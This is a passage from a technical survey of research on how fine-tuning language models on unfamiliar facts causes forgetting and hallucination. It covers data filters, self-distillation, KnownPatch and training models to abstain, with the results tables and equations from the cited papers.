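$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

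Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown training questions that the model currently answers correctly, and $|D|$ is the size of the whole training set. The fit is close ($R^2 = 0.86$).

Suppose half of a fine-tuning set is Unknown, and at early stopping the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the Unknown half, which are 0.45 and 0.05 of the whole set. The formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. After 50 epochs both shares are 0.5, and the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. The measured accuracies for this mix were 43.0% and 38.8%. The formula is too low at both points, but its predicted fall of 3.4 points is not far from the measured 4.2.

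The number of Unknown answers a model learns rises with training time, so the regression alone can't separate their effects. Results from the filtered sets separate them, because models trained on those sets lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50.

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also made the model worse at kinds of question that were absent from training. On seven other relations, such as who founded a company, the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. Accuracy on these relations fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations used in training.

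### Which known facts help most

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the best-known facts make the best training data, as one might expect if Unknown facts do harm. They trained on 6,142 questions from one category at a time, and on a set with the natural proportions of all four. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training set | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
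|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best results. Accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions was 69.9% at early stopping, against 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts, with almost no loss of accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts, by contrast, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown test questions wrong, although before training it had answered every one of them correctly under all ten prompts.

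The natural mix has the composition expected of a random sample, so it serves as the random baseline. Training only on MaybeKnown facts beat it by 0.1 percentage points with early stopping, which isn't statistically significant, and by 1.4 points after 50 epochs. The gain appears larger, at 6.1 and 17.4 points, when the comparison is with the Unknown set. With early stopping, a random sample therefore gives nearly all the benefit of selecting MaybeKnown facts, even though more than a third of its facts are Unknown.

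The researchers also tried keeping the Unknown questions but replacing their answers with "I don't know". When half the training set was Unknown and training stopped early, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with training on the original answers, right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% of all test questions (58.7% × 61.8%), while wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. With longer training, accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 epochs.

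All of these results come from one model giving short answers. The sorting alone took more than 15 million model runs, which made it hard to repeat the experiment on other models.

### The harm as forgetting

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and measured forgetting on held-out HighlyKnown questions.

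In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first two epochs, while the model was learning the format of the task. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the Unknown questions, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The two larger models finished 11 to 12 points below controls trained without those questions.

Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less securely, dropping by about 21 points on held-out MaybeKnown facts in the small model and 18 to 19 in the larger ones. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found no such link in a study of codes for biological terms, where neither a measure of latent knowledge nor a term's popularity predicted which known codes a model would lose. However, that analysis covered only 43 known codes and may have been too small to detect a link. It did find that codes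 included in the fine-tuning data were 90% less likely to degrade than those left out.

### Changing the training instead of the data

Kaplan and colleagues next used the same mixed data to test whether a model could learn the task without the harm. In one approach, they updated only some of the weights. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen 2.5-1.5B.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
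|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| All weights, Unknown questions removed | – | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because it stopped the model from learning new ones. When the researchers updated smaller parts of the feed-forward layers, forgetting rose with the share of new facts learned, so attention has no special role. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, updating all the attention layers no longer prevented forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one matrix in each attention layer.

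*Self-distillation* lets the model learn the new facts as well. Kaplan and colleagues trained for one epoch on known facts, so that the model learned the format, and kept a frozen copy as the *teacher*. They then trained on the full mix with a second term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when teacher and student give every possible next token the same probability, and grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight $\lambda$ was 1, and setting $\tau$ to 0.5 sharpened both distributions before the comparison. The first term trains the model to give each new answer, while the second discourages other changes to its output. Forgetting fell from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

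Limiting changes to the weights themselves worked much less well. Four methods that restricted how far or in how many directions the weights could move, including LoRA, which trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, reached 80 to 83% on the held-out facts at their best settings. The benefit of the KL term seems to come from the teacher's leading candidates for each token. In a related test with invented places, applying the term to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as using the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

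Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely consists of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. Before training, the model's accuracy on held-out known facts was 82.0%. After five epochs, it was 79.5% with standard SFT, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares responses with reference responses, self-distillation did about as well as standard SFT (52.3% and 50.5%), and attention-only training did somewhat worse (47.2%).

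There were only 229 factual questions, so each one changes accuracy by about 0.4 points, and the standard run ended with six fewer correct answers than it started with. Its accuracy was 86.9% after the third epoch, the highest in any run, and stopping there would have preserved factual accuracy as well as either remedy did. But its AlpacaEval score peaked one epoch later, when factual accuracy had already fallen to 80.3%, so a developer choosing the stopping point by response quality would have stopped too late.

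### Three possible causes

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the forgetting. The first is that the model copies the habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer (discussed in the section on training models to say "I don't know"). The second is that new facts push out old ones because the weights have no capacity left. The third is that facts the model represents in similar ways interfere with each other.

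To tell them apart, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Half the experiment used place names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other half used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both halves used the same question, countries and training, and the model learned all the new facts in each.

Fine-tuning on facts about a million invented places with name-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points. When the places had identifiers instead, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented ones or identifiers hardly changed either figure, so the difference came from how the places were named rather than from the answers.

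In a second experiment, the researchers varied the resemblance gradually by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of identifiers. Each condition had 10,000 places. The researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely the untrained model's internal representations of these places resembled those of real cities.

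| Invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 |

These results are hard to reconcile with a habit of answering that develops regardless of what the questions look like, but they don't rule out a narrower habit. A model might learn to guess when a question contains a city-like name and treat identifiers as a separate kind of input, in which case the losses would also rise with resemblance.

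Capacity is a poor explanation for this model, but the test needed only a small fraction of what the model can store. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts need under 8 million bits. At the 2 bits per parameter estimated in *Physics of Language Models*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store 3 billion bits. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that small models pretrained until they were almost full could not learn new information without overwriting old knowledge. Capacity may therefore matter in models closer to their limit.

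### Why overlap predicts forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simplified model of factual memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix $W$ that adds up one product for every stored fact, where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The model returns the answer with the highest score $s_y(x)$:

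$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

A model's keys overlap, so a query about one subject, such as Milan, also retrieves a little of what the model has stored under similar subjects. This would not happen if all the keys were at right angles to each other.

Now suppose SFT teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. To a first approximation, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ (the size of the step) adds

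$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The step moves the output for Bergadena towards Greece and away from whatever the model would have answered. But the same matrix also answers questions about Milan. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by Milan's key shows how much the score of Greece changes there:

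$$\Delta s_{\text{Greece}}(\text{Milan}) = \eta\;\big(u_{\text{Greece}} \cdot (u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\big)\;\big(k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the same for every old fact. The second depends on Milan and measures how much the two keys overlap. An identifier assigned to Greece produces an equally strong push, but its key overlaps less with Milan's, so less of the push reaches Milan.

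Thousands of new facts push in different directions and partly cancel out, as the steps of a random walk do. Their typical combined effect on an old fact $h$ grows with the square root of $S_h$, the sum of the squared overlaps between its key and each new key. The model forgets the fact when the disturbance exceeds the margin $m_h$ by which the right answer led its closest rival:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

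where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting should rise with the number of new facts, their overlap with old ones and the learning rate, and fall with the model's confidence in the old fact. The last point fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts.

One can roughly check the formula against the table by using the similarities as overlaps and the tail of a normal curve as $g$. If the margin is set to give a loss of 2.1 points for random identifiers, the predicted loss for name-like places is 9.9 points, close to the measured 10.3. At a million facts, the same calculation gives losses of 45 points for name-like places and 42 for identifiers, but the measured losses were 39 and at most 4. The formula predicts the order of the losses but not their sizes, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that it predicts the order. A likely reason for the error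 in sizes is that part of the measured similarity is common to all keys, and pushes through that common part cancel out when the new answers are spread evenly over many countries.

Learning a new fact can also distort a model's answers to unrelated questions. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned from a single text that joy is the colour vermilion. The model then also gave vermilion as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. The probability the model assigned to the word before training predicted how far the word would spread to unrelated contexts.

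### Hidden facts and erased facts

A model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may still hold the fact in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, with each group's answers drawn from a different half of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned the models on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, only the slow decline occurred.

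In the researchers' explanation, the overlap has two parts. The first is a component common to every key, since all the questions have the same form. If all the new answers lie in one region, training pushes every old fact towards that region at once, which hides the old answers but preserves the differences between them. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shift starts to hurt its accuracy on them too, and training reverses it. When the researchers subtracted the shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared. The second part, overlap between particular facts, causes the slow decline and does lasting damage.

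Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model. Its recall of real facts collapsed, then recovered when the new facts were about invented people but not when they were about real products and their makers, perhaps because the kind of product hints at the kind of maker, so the common shift stays useful. Even in the product case, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts. The kind of answer mattered in these experiments but hardly at all in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, possibly because Kaplan and colleagues mixed known facts into the training data, while Palit and colleagues used only new facts.

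Researchers also disagree about which part of the network is responsible. Zucchet and colleagues saw recall of already learned biographies collapse within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on biographies of new people, while the model's attention patterns stayed stable. They reproduced the collapse in a small network with no attention, which suggests that the feed-forward layers are responsible. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that models trained on unknown facts attended less to the name in the question, and that accuracy fell along with this attention. Penalising changes in the attention layers' output reduced forgetting on the affected type of question and on a test of real facts.

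Dang and colleagues suggest that overlap in wording matters, as well as overlap in names. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested it on rewritten versions of the same tasks. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on versions with similar wording and by 6 to 7 points on versions with different wording. Whether the rewriting preserved the original meaning made little difference.

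### Consequences for choosing examples

A filter that removes all Unknown facts treats them as equally harmful. The experiments suggest that a few thousand arbitrary codes could do less damage than the same number of facts about towns with ordinary names. Developers can measure overlap before training, so they could include it in a selection score. But most facts they want to teach concern people, places and products with ordinary names, so this score might identify few harmless ones.

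The effect of unknown facts also depends on whether the training data includes known facts of the same type. Dang and colleagues replaced part of the training data for one type of fact, such as people's university subjects, with unknown facts. Accuracy fell slowly at first when they kept the remaining known facts of that type, but dropped sharply when they removed them, even when there were few unknown facts. A training set with a low overall share of unknown facts can therefore still do harm if all its facts of one type are unknown.

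Adding known facts to the training data slows the learning of new ones. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B up to 3,000 unknown facts. In almost every setting, more facts moved to a lower knowledge category than to a higher one, and mixing in HighlyKnown facts gave the best balance. But with ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones, the model learned 48% of the new facts in ten epochs, compared with 98% without the known facts. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, training on only the best-known facts cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to 5%.

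Changing the training method can replace filtering. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, removing the Unknown questions preserved 95.8% of the held-out facts, while self-distillation on the unfiltered data preserved 90.8% and taught the model most of the new facts. In the two larger models, the gap between the two methods was only 2 to 3 points. The Alpaca runs also did not require sorting facts into known and unknown before training. Marek and colleagues also report that *replay*, in which the model trains on text it generated before fine-tuning, almost eliminated forgetting as long as the model had spare capacity.

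For a developer who doesn't need the model to learn the new facts, early stopping takes even less work than filtering the data. Studies of a filter should compare it with early-stopped training on a random sample, because a filter can look very effective after 50 epochs but provide almost no benefit after ten.

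## Filtering fine-tuning examples by what the model already knows

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 170 answers per question to separate known facts from unknown ones. Few developers have enough compute to do this for a large dataset, so practical filters estimate familiarity from signals that take less compute, such as a subject's popularity, the agreement between a few sampled answers, or the model's internal activations when it processes a claim.

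### Well-known and obscure facts

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, ranked questions by a Wikipedia popularity count for their subject, assuming that popular subjects appear more often in pretraining text. Computing this score doesn't require running a model. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on either the more popular or the less popular half of the questions.

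Questions about popular subjects might also have different kinds of answers from questions about obscure ones, so a controlled test used only "USA", "soccer" and "actor" as training answers in both halves. On test questions with other answers, accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the obscure half. Training on the popular half instead of the obscure half made little difference for the most popular test subjects, but it helped more as test subjects became less popular and so less like those in the training data.

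Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a one-layer model that reads two tokens, the subject $s$ and a token $p$ for the type of question. It scores the possible answers as

$$\text{scores} = \alpha\,W\phi(s) + (1-\alpha)\,W\phi(p)$$

where $\phi$ gives a token's vector, the matrix $W$ holds the stored associations, and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the subject. Suppose the question asks for the occupation of a geologist. The name contributes 3 to the score of "geologist", and the question type contributes 2 to "actor", a common occupation. With attention split evenly, "geologist" wins by 1.5 to 1.0. If attention to the name falls to 0.3, "actor" wins by 1.4 to 0.9, although the model still stores the right answer. A better-stored fact that contributes 8 would survive the same shift, by 2.4 to 1.4.

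Training on a weakly stored fact can shift the model's attention away from the subject's name, because the type of question then predicts the answer better than the name does. This shift affects every question of that type. Training on well-stored facts moves attention back to the name. Ghosal and colleagues prove this for a one-layer model, and they also found that Llama-7B attended less to the subject after training on obscure facts.

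If training on well-known facts undoes the damage from obscure ones, a mixed sample should do nearly as well as one selected for popularity. In a test of this, training on a random half of the questions gave only slightly lower accuracy than training on the most popular half, and much higher accuracy than training on the least popular half. The large difference between popular and obscure facts is therefore mostly a reason to avoid training only on obscure facts, which random sampling already does.

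### NOVA: familiarity from sampled answers

Popularity is only a rough guide to what a particular model has stored. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NOVA, a five-step method for filtering general instruction data that measures familiarity from the model's own answers.

1. **Sample.** The base model writes ten answers to each instruction.
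2. **Measure the spread.** Each answer has an internal vector, taken from the last layer at its final token. The spread $F_{\text{ins}}$ is a constant plus half the total variance of the ten vectors. (The paper calls this a differential entropy, which would use the logarithms of the variances.)
3. **Compare with the target.** A small language model groups sampled answers that imply each other and finds the group that the dataset's target answer belongs to. $F_{\text{res}}$ is the share of the ten answers in that group.
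4. **Combine.** Familiarity is $F_{\text{res}}/F_{\text{ins}}$, which is high when the answers agree with each other and with the target.
5. **Rank and select.** A separate reward model scores the quality of each example. NOVA averages an example's ranks for familiarity and quality, and keeps the top 5, 10 or 15% of the dataset.

If the model answers "Sydney" six times and "Canberra" four times, and the target is "Canberra", $F_{\text{res}}$ is 0.4. The score is harder to interpret for open-ended tasks. Of the 52,002 instructions in Alpaca, the most familiar is to give the opposite of "assured", with the target "Doubtful", and the least familiar is to suggest five songs for a summer night's party. Ten good playlists would all differ, so a low score may mean that a task has many good answers rather than that its target contains unknown facts.

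Scoring Alpaca takes about 520,000 sampled answers and up to 5.7 million comparisons by the small model. Si and colleagues point out that developers do this scoring only once, before training, and that it doesn't slow down the finished model.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained on a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. The FActScore is for 500 short biographies, and MT-Bench tests instruction following.

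| Training data | FActScore | Claims per biography | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9 | 32.0 | 64.3 |
| 5%, by NOVA's quality score alone | 43.7 | – | 65.2 |
| 5%, by three other published filters | 46.7 to 47.2 | 39.2 to 42.3 | 65.0 to 66.2 |
| 5%, by NOVA | 50.5 | 33.8 | 64.6 |
| 5%, by familiarity alone | 55.6 | – | 48.6 |

NOVA raised FActScore by 8.6 points without making the biographies shorter, and the model answered every request. With Llama-3-70B, a much larger model than most in this field, the score rose from 53.7 to 60.9.

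Si and colleagues did not train on a random 5%, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the selection. The closest comparison is with the 5% subsets chosen for quality, which gained between 1.8 and 5.3 points over the full dataset. Training on less data may produce some of this gain by itself. With three epochs and 16 examples per step, the model takes about 490 training steps on 5% of the data and 9,750 on all of it. A small subset therefore works somewhat like early stopping, which protects stored facts regardless of which examples are in the subset.

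The results for larger subsets fit this explanation. NOVA's gain fell from 8.6 points with 5% of the data to 5.0 with 15%, and the gain from a quality filter called IFD fell from 4.8 to 1.0. NOVA's 5% subset scored 3.3 to 6.8 points higher than the other 5% subsets, but its lead over a random subset could be smaller. Si and colleagues argue that quality filters favour expert-level answers full of unfamiliar facts. If so, those filters may do worse than random selection.

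Filtering by familiarity alone gave the highest FActScore but cut the MT-Bench score by a quarter, so NOVA also uses a quality score. If the familiarity filter favours short targets like "Doubtful", the model may also have written shorter biographies, which can raise FActScore by itself.

### Filtering single claims

A biography can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, and a filter that drops whole examples removes both. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) filtered individual claims instead. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B-it and Llama-2-7B-Chat to write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms.

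The study compared two sources of training text. *Gold* text came from Wikipedia, and *generated* text came from the model itself, which wrote ten answers to each prompt. A language model split the text into claims, a filter removed some of them, and another language model merged the rest into a new answer. If no claims were left, the new answer was a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the subject.

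They also compared two filters:

- The *external* filter uses MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, to test whether the gold document supports a claim. MiniCheck agreed with human verdicts on 83% of claims in a separate set of biographies. The researchers treated all gold text as supported, so this filter did not remove anything from it as false.
- The *internal* filter uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's activations as it reads the claim. Newman and colleagues trained the probes on text about 151 to 250 other subjects per domain, using MiniCheck's verdicts as labels. The internal filter therefore still needs documents, but only for a small part of the data.

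The internal filter removed more claims than the external one, so differences in answer length could have distorted the comparison. To prevent this, the researchers counted the supported claims for each training example under all four combinations of source and filter, and kept only the smallest number, $p$, in every condition. They kept the $p$ highest-scoring claims when filtering, and the first $p$ claims in the document for unfiltered gold text.

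Training on true text often did little for *factuality*, the percentage of a model's claims that the documents support, and sometimes lowered it. The factuality of Mistral's biographies reached 54.9% after training on gold text, compared with 69.5% after training on generated text that had been filtered externally. Llama-2's factuality on plots fell from 47.4% to 25.8% after training on gold summaries. Newman and colleagues suggest that this is because gold text contains more claims that are unfamiliar to the model. A similar result with retrieved text appears in the section on preference labels.

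Filtering the gold text with the probe raised factuality by 6 to 30 points in most settings, although the probe rejected every gold claim for Llama-2's biographies. On generated text, the documents supported only 64 to 86% of the claims the probe kept, yet the models trained on those claims were usually more factual than those trained on externally filtered text.

### How much of the gain comes from the filter

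Newman and colleagues also trained on $p$ claims drawn at random from the generated text, whether true or false. This *random* condition removes as many claims as the filters do, so it shows the effect of training on shorter answers by the same model. The table gives factuality in percent. The last column gives the random condition's gain as a share of the total gain from internal filtering.

| Model and domain | Before training | Random | External filter | Internal filter | Share of gain from random |
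|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 | 51% |
| Mistral, plots | 13.6 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 | 67% |
| Mistral, medical terms | 34.6 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 19% |
| Gemma, biographies | 25.5 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 | 49% |
| Gemma, plots | 28.7 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 | 25% |
| Gemma, medical terms | 43.6 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 | 25% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 31.6 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 | 31% |
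| Llama-2, plots | 47.4 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 26% |
| Llama-2, medical terms | 33.2 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 25% |

For Mistral's biographies, the total gain was 47.0 points. Selecting claims at random gave 23.8 points, selecting them using documents (the external filter) added 16.1, and using the probe instead (the internal filter) added another 7.1. For medical terms, the same steps added 6.5, 19.8 and 7.9 points. In all nine settings, the internal filter beat random selection, by 9 to 28 points, but it beat the external filter by only 0.1 to 7.9 points.

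The random condition still partly depended on the filters, because they determined $p$. If the filters found few supported claims about a person, the random text was also short, and if they found none, it was presumably a refusal. After training on random claims, Mistral declined to write 28.5% of biographies, compared with 1.2% before. A baseline that ignored the filters completely might have gained less, so the table may understate what filtering contributes.

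The table may also overstate the lead over random claims, because MiniCheck graded the finished models after supplying both the external filter's verdicts and the probe's training labels. Some of the lead may therefore come from the models learning to write the kinds of claims that MiniCheck accepts.

The filter's share of the gain comes from labeling as well as selection. The filter determines which claims appear in the target answer, so its output also serves as a label. A model trained on the filtered text learns which of its own claims to repeat, which it could not learn from a random selection.

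### Shorter, vaguer answers

The models became more factual partly by writing much less. Mistral made 63.1 claims per biography before training. After training on internally filtered text, it made 10.5 and declined 29.3% of requests. The table combines these figures into a rough number of claims per request, counting each refusal as zero.

| Training text for Mistral's biographies | Claims per written biography | Requests declined | Supported claims per request | Unsupported claims per request |
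|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.1 | 1.2% | 18.5 | 43.9 |
| Gold | 10.1 | 26.9% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Generated, random | 12.5 | 28.5% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Generated, external filter | 11.2 | 27.6% | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Generated, internal filter | 10.5 | 29.3% | 5.7 | 1.7 |

Internal filtering removed 96% of the unsupported claims but also 69% of the supported ones. The rise in the share of supported claims, from 29.6% to 76.6%, therefore greatly overstates how much the biographies improved for a reader who wants information. This problem affects the comparison with the model trained on random claims much less, because that model wrote about as much as the filtered one and declined to answer about as often. The filtered model made more supported claims than the random one and less than half as many unsupported ones.

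Abstention makes the comparison less clear in some other settings. On medical terms, Mistral declined 18.3% of requests after internal filtering and 3.3% after external filtering, and the rate varied widely between runs. On plots, it declined 66.5% of requests after training on random claims, so its 52.1% factuality score covers only about a third of the prompts.

Counting claims also doesn't measure how informative they are. When the filters disagreed about claims on the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, the internal filter accepted "Von Raumer died" and "Raumer published books", while the external filter accepted that he became a professor at the University of Halle. Claims that only the internal filter accepted were shorter on average in every setting, so some of its advantage may come from teaching models to make safer, vaguer statements.

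Two annotators rated only the level of detail in 100 of the biographies that Mistral wrote after internal filtering. They gave 37% the top rating, for a solid answer with many details. In many of the others, Mistral was vague or abstained. The annotators did not rate biographies from the random or external conditions, so their ratings can't show how much of the vagueness comes from the internal filter.

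Newman and colleagues also tested short answers to TriviaQA questions. Before training, Mistral answered 68.3% of the questions correctly and 31.7% incorrectly, and never abstained. After training on its own answers, filtered externally, it declined 19% of the questions and answered 72.9% of the rest correctly. Across all questions, about 59% of its answers were right and 22% were wrong. The internal filter did slightly worse, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. In this test, filtering reduced false answers by making the model abstain more, but it also reduced the number of correct answers.

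### KnownPatch: known facts at the end

Dang and colleagues argue that perfect filtering is neither feasible nor effective. Real examples mix facts with instructions and reasoning, so it is often unclear which parts the model doesn't know, and dropping whole examples wastes data. An imperfect filter may also leave a few unknown facts of some type but no known facts of that type, which was particularly harmful in their experiments.

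An alternative, KnownPatch, keeps all the data and changes only the order. Developers find a small set of examples that the model clearly knows and train on those last. This takes much less work than classifying the whole dataset, because they can leave any doubtful example out of that set.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B with invented people, each of whom had a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They first taught the model facts about some of these people, and counted those facts as known. They then fine-tuned the model on unknown facts, followed by known facts, which made up the final 5, 10 or 20% of the data. The test covered other people whose facts the model had been taught beforehand but who did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

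This study did include a random baseline of equal size, which used the same data in shuffled order, so training ended with a random mixture of examples instead of known ones. KnownPatch did better than this baseline at every percentage of known examples. Dang and colleagues' charts show that 5% of known examples recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy. With 20%, the model came very close to one trained entirely on known facts, and it did better than that model on real facts from Wikidata.

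KnownPatch also helped when the final examples left out one type of fact, such as birth years. None of the test facts were in the final examples, so KnownPatch can't have retaught them to the model. Most of the recovered facts must therefore still have been in the weights, as in the experiments of Palit and colleagues. Attention to the person's name also recovered, as Ghosal and colleagues' theory would predict.

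These results show that KnownPatch protects old facts, but they don't show how many of the new facts the model retains after the final stage. The test was also extreme, since the model knew none of the facts in the examples before the final ones. Ordinary instruction data already includes many known facts, so the order might matter less.

### Do filters discard useful facts?

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to teach it facts it lacks, for example about a new product. In those cases, a familiarity filter would remove the examples they care about most.

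Newman and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on what the model already knows, so in a domain where the model knows nothing, it would learn only to decline. They leave to future work the problem of adding new knowledge without encouraging hallucination. They also warn that if a model knows less about people of a certain gender or race, it may learn to decline requests about them more often.

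Ghosal and colleagues suggest teaching well-known facts first and obscure ones afterwards, the reverse of the order in KnownPatch, but they did not test this. Their theory offers some support for both orders. Teaching well-known facts first could strengthen attention to names before the obscure facts weaken it, while teaching them last could restore that attention. Comparing the two orders on the same data would show which preserves more old facts and how many new ones the model keeps under each.

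Another option is to teach new facts through further pretraining before SFT starts. Dang and colleagues found that this could do similar harm, so moving new facts to an earlier stage does not by itself make them safe to learn. When they used ten times the usual amount of data, accuracy on known birth years was 81.7% if all the added facts were already known and 13.0% if the added birth years were unknown. The damage was mild in a short run and grew with the number of training steps.

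## Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can keep unfamiliar questions in the training data and change the target answer to "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this, wrong answers fell by more than half, but right answers fell too. The methods below differ mainly in how many right answers a model loses for each error it avoids.

### Unfamiliar examples set the default answer

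Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why such labels affect questions outside the training set. On a familiar question, fine-tuning can build on associations that the model has already stored. On an unfamiliar one it has little to build on, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions tend to have. The best it can do without using the question at all is a "blind guess":

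$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer (or the reward, in reinforcement learning) and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In SFT, the blind guess is the distribution of target answers in that set. Suppose half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the target B and half have C. Spreading the probability evenly over four letters gives a loss of 1.39 per question, while splitting it evenly between B and C gives 0.69. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns this guess and uses it whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

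They tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%, and a TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of 12 sampled answers were wrong. On MMLU, they trained one model with the target answers to unfamiliar questions spread evenly over the four letters, and another with half of those targets B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

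One experiment on TriviaQA compared three training sets. The model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. As a control, the third set had just as many "I don't know" targets but placed them on random questions, and the model trained on it gave answers that did not vary with familiarity. The abstentions were useful only when the developers had first identified the questions the model couldn't answer.

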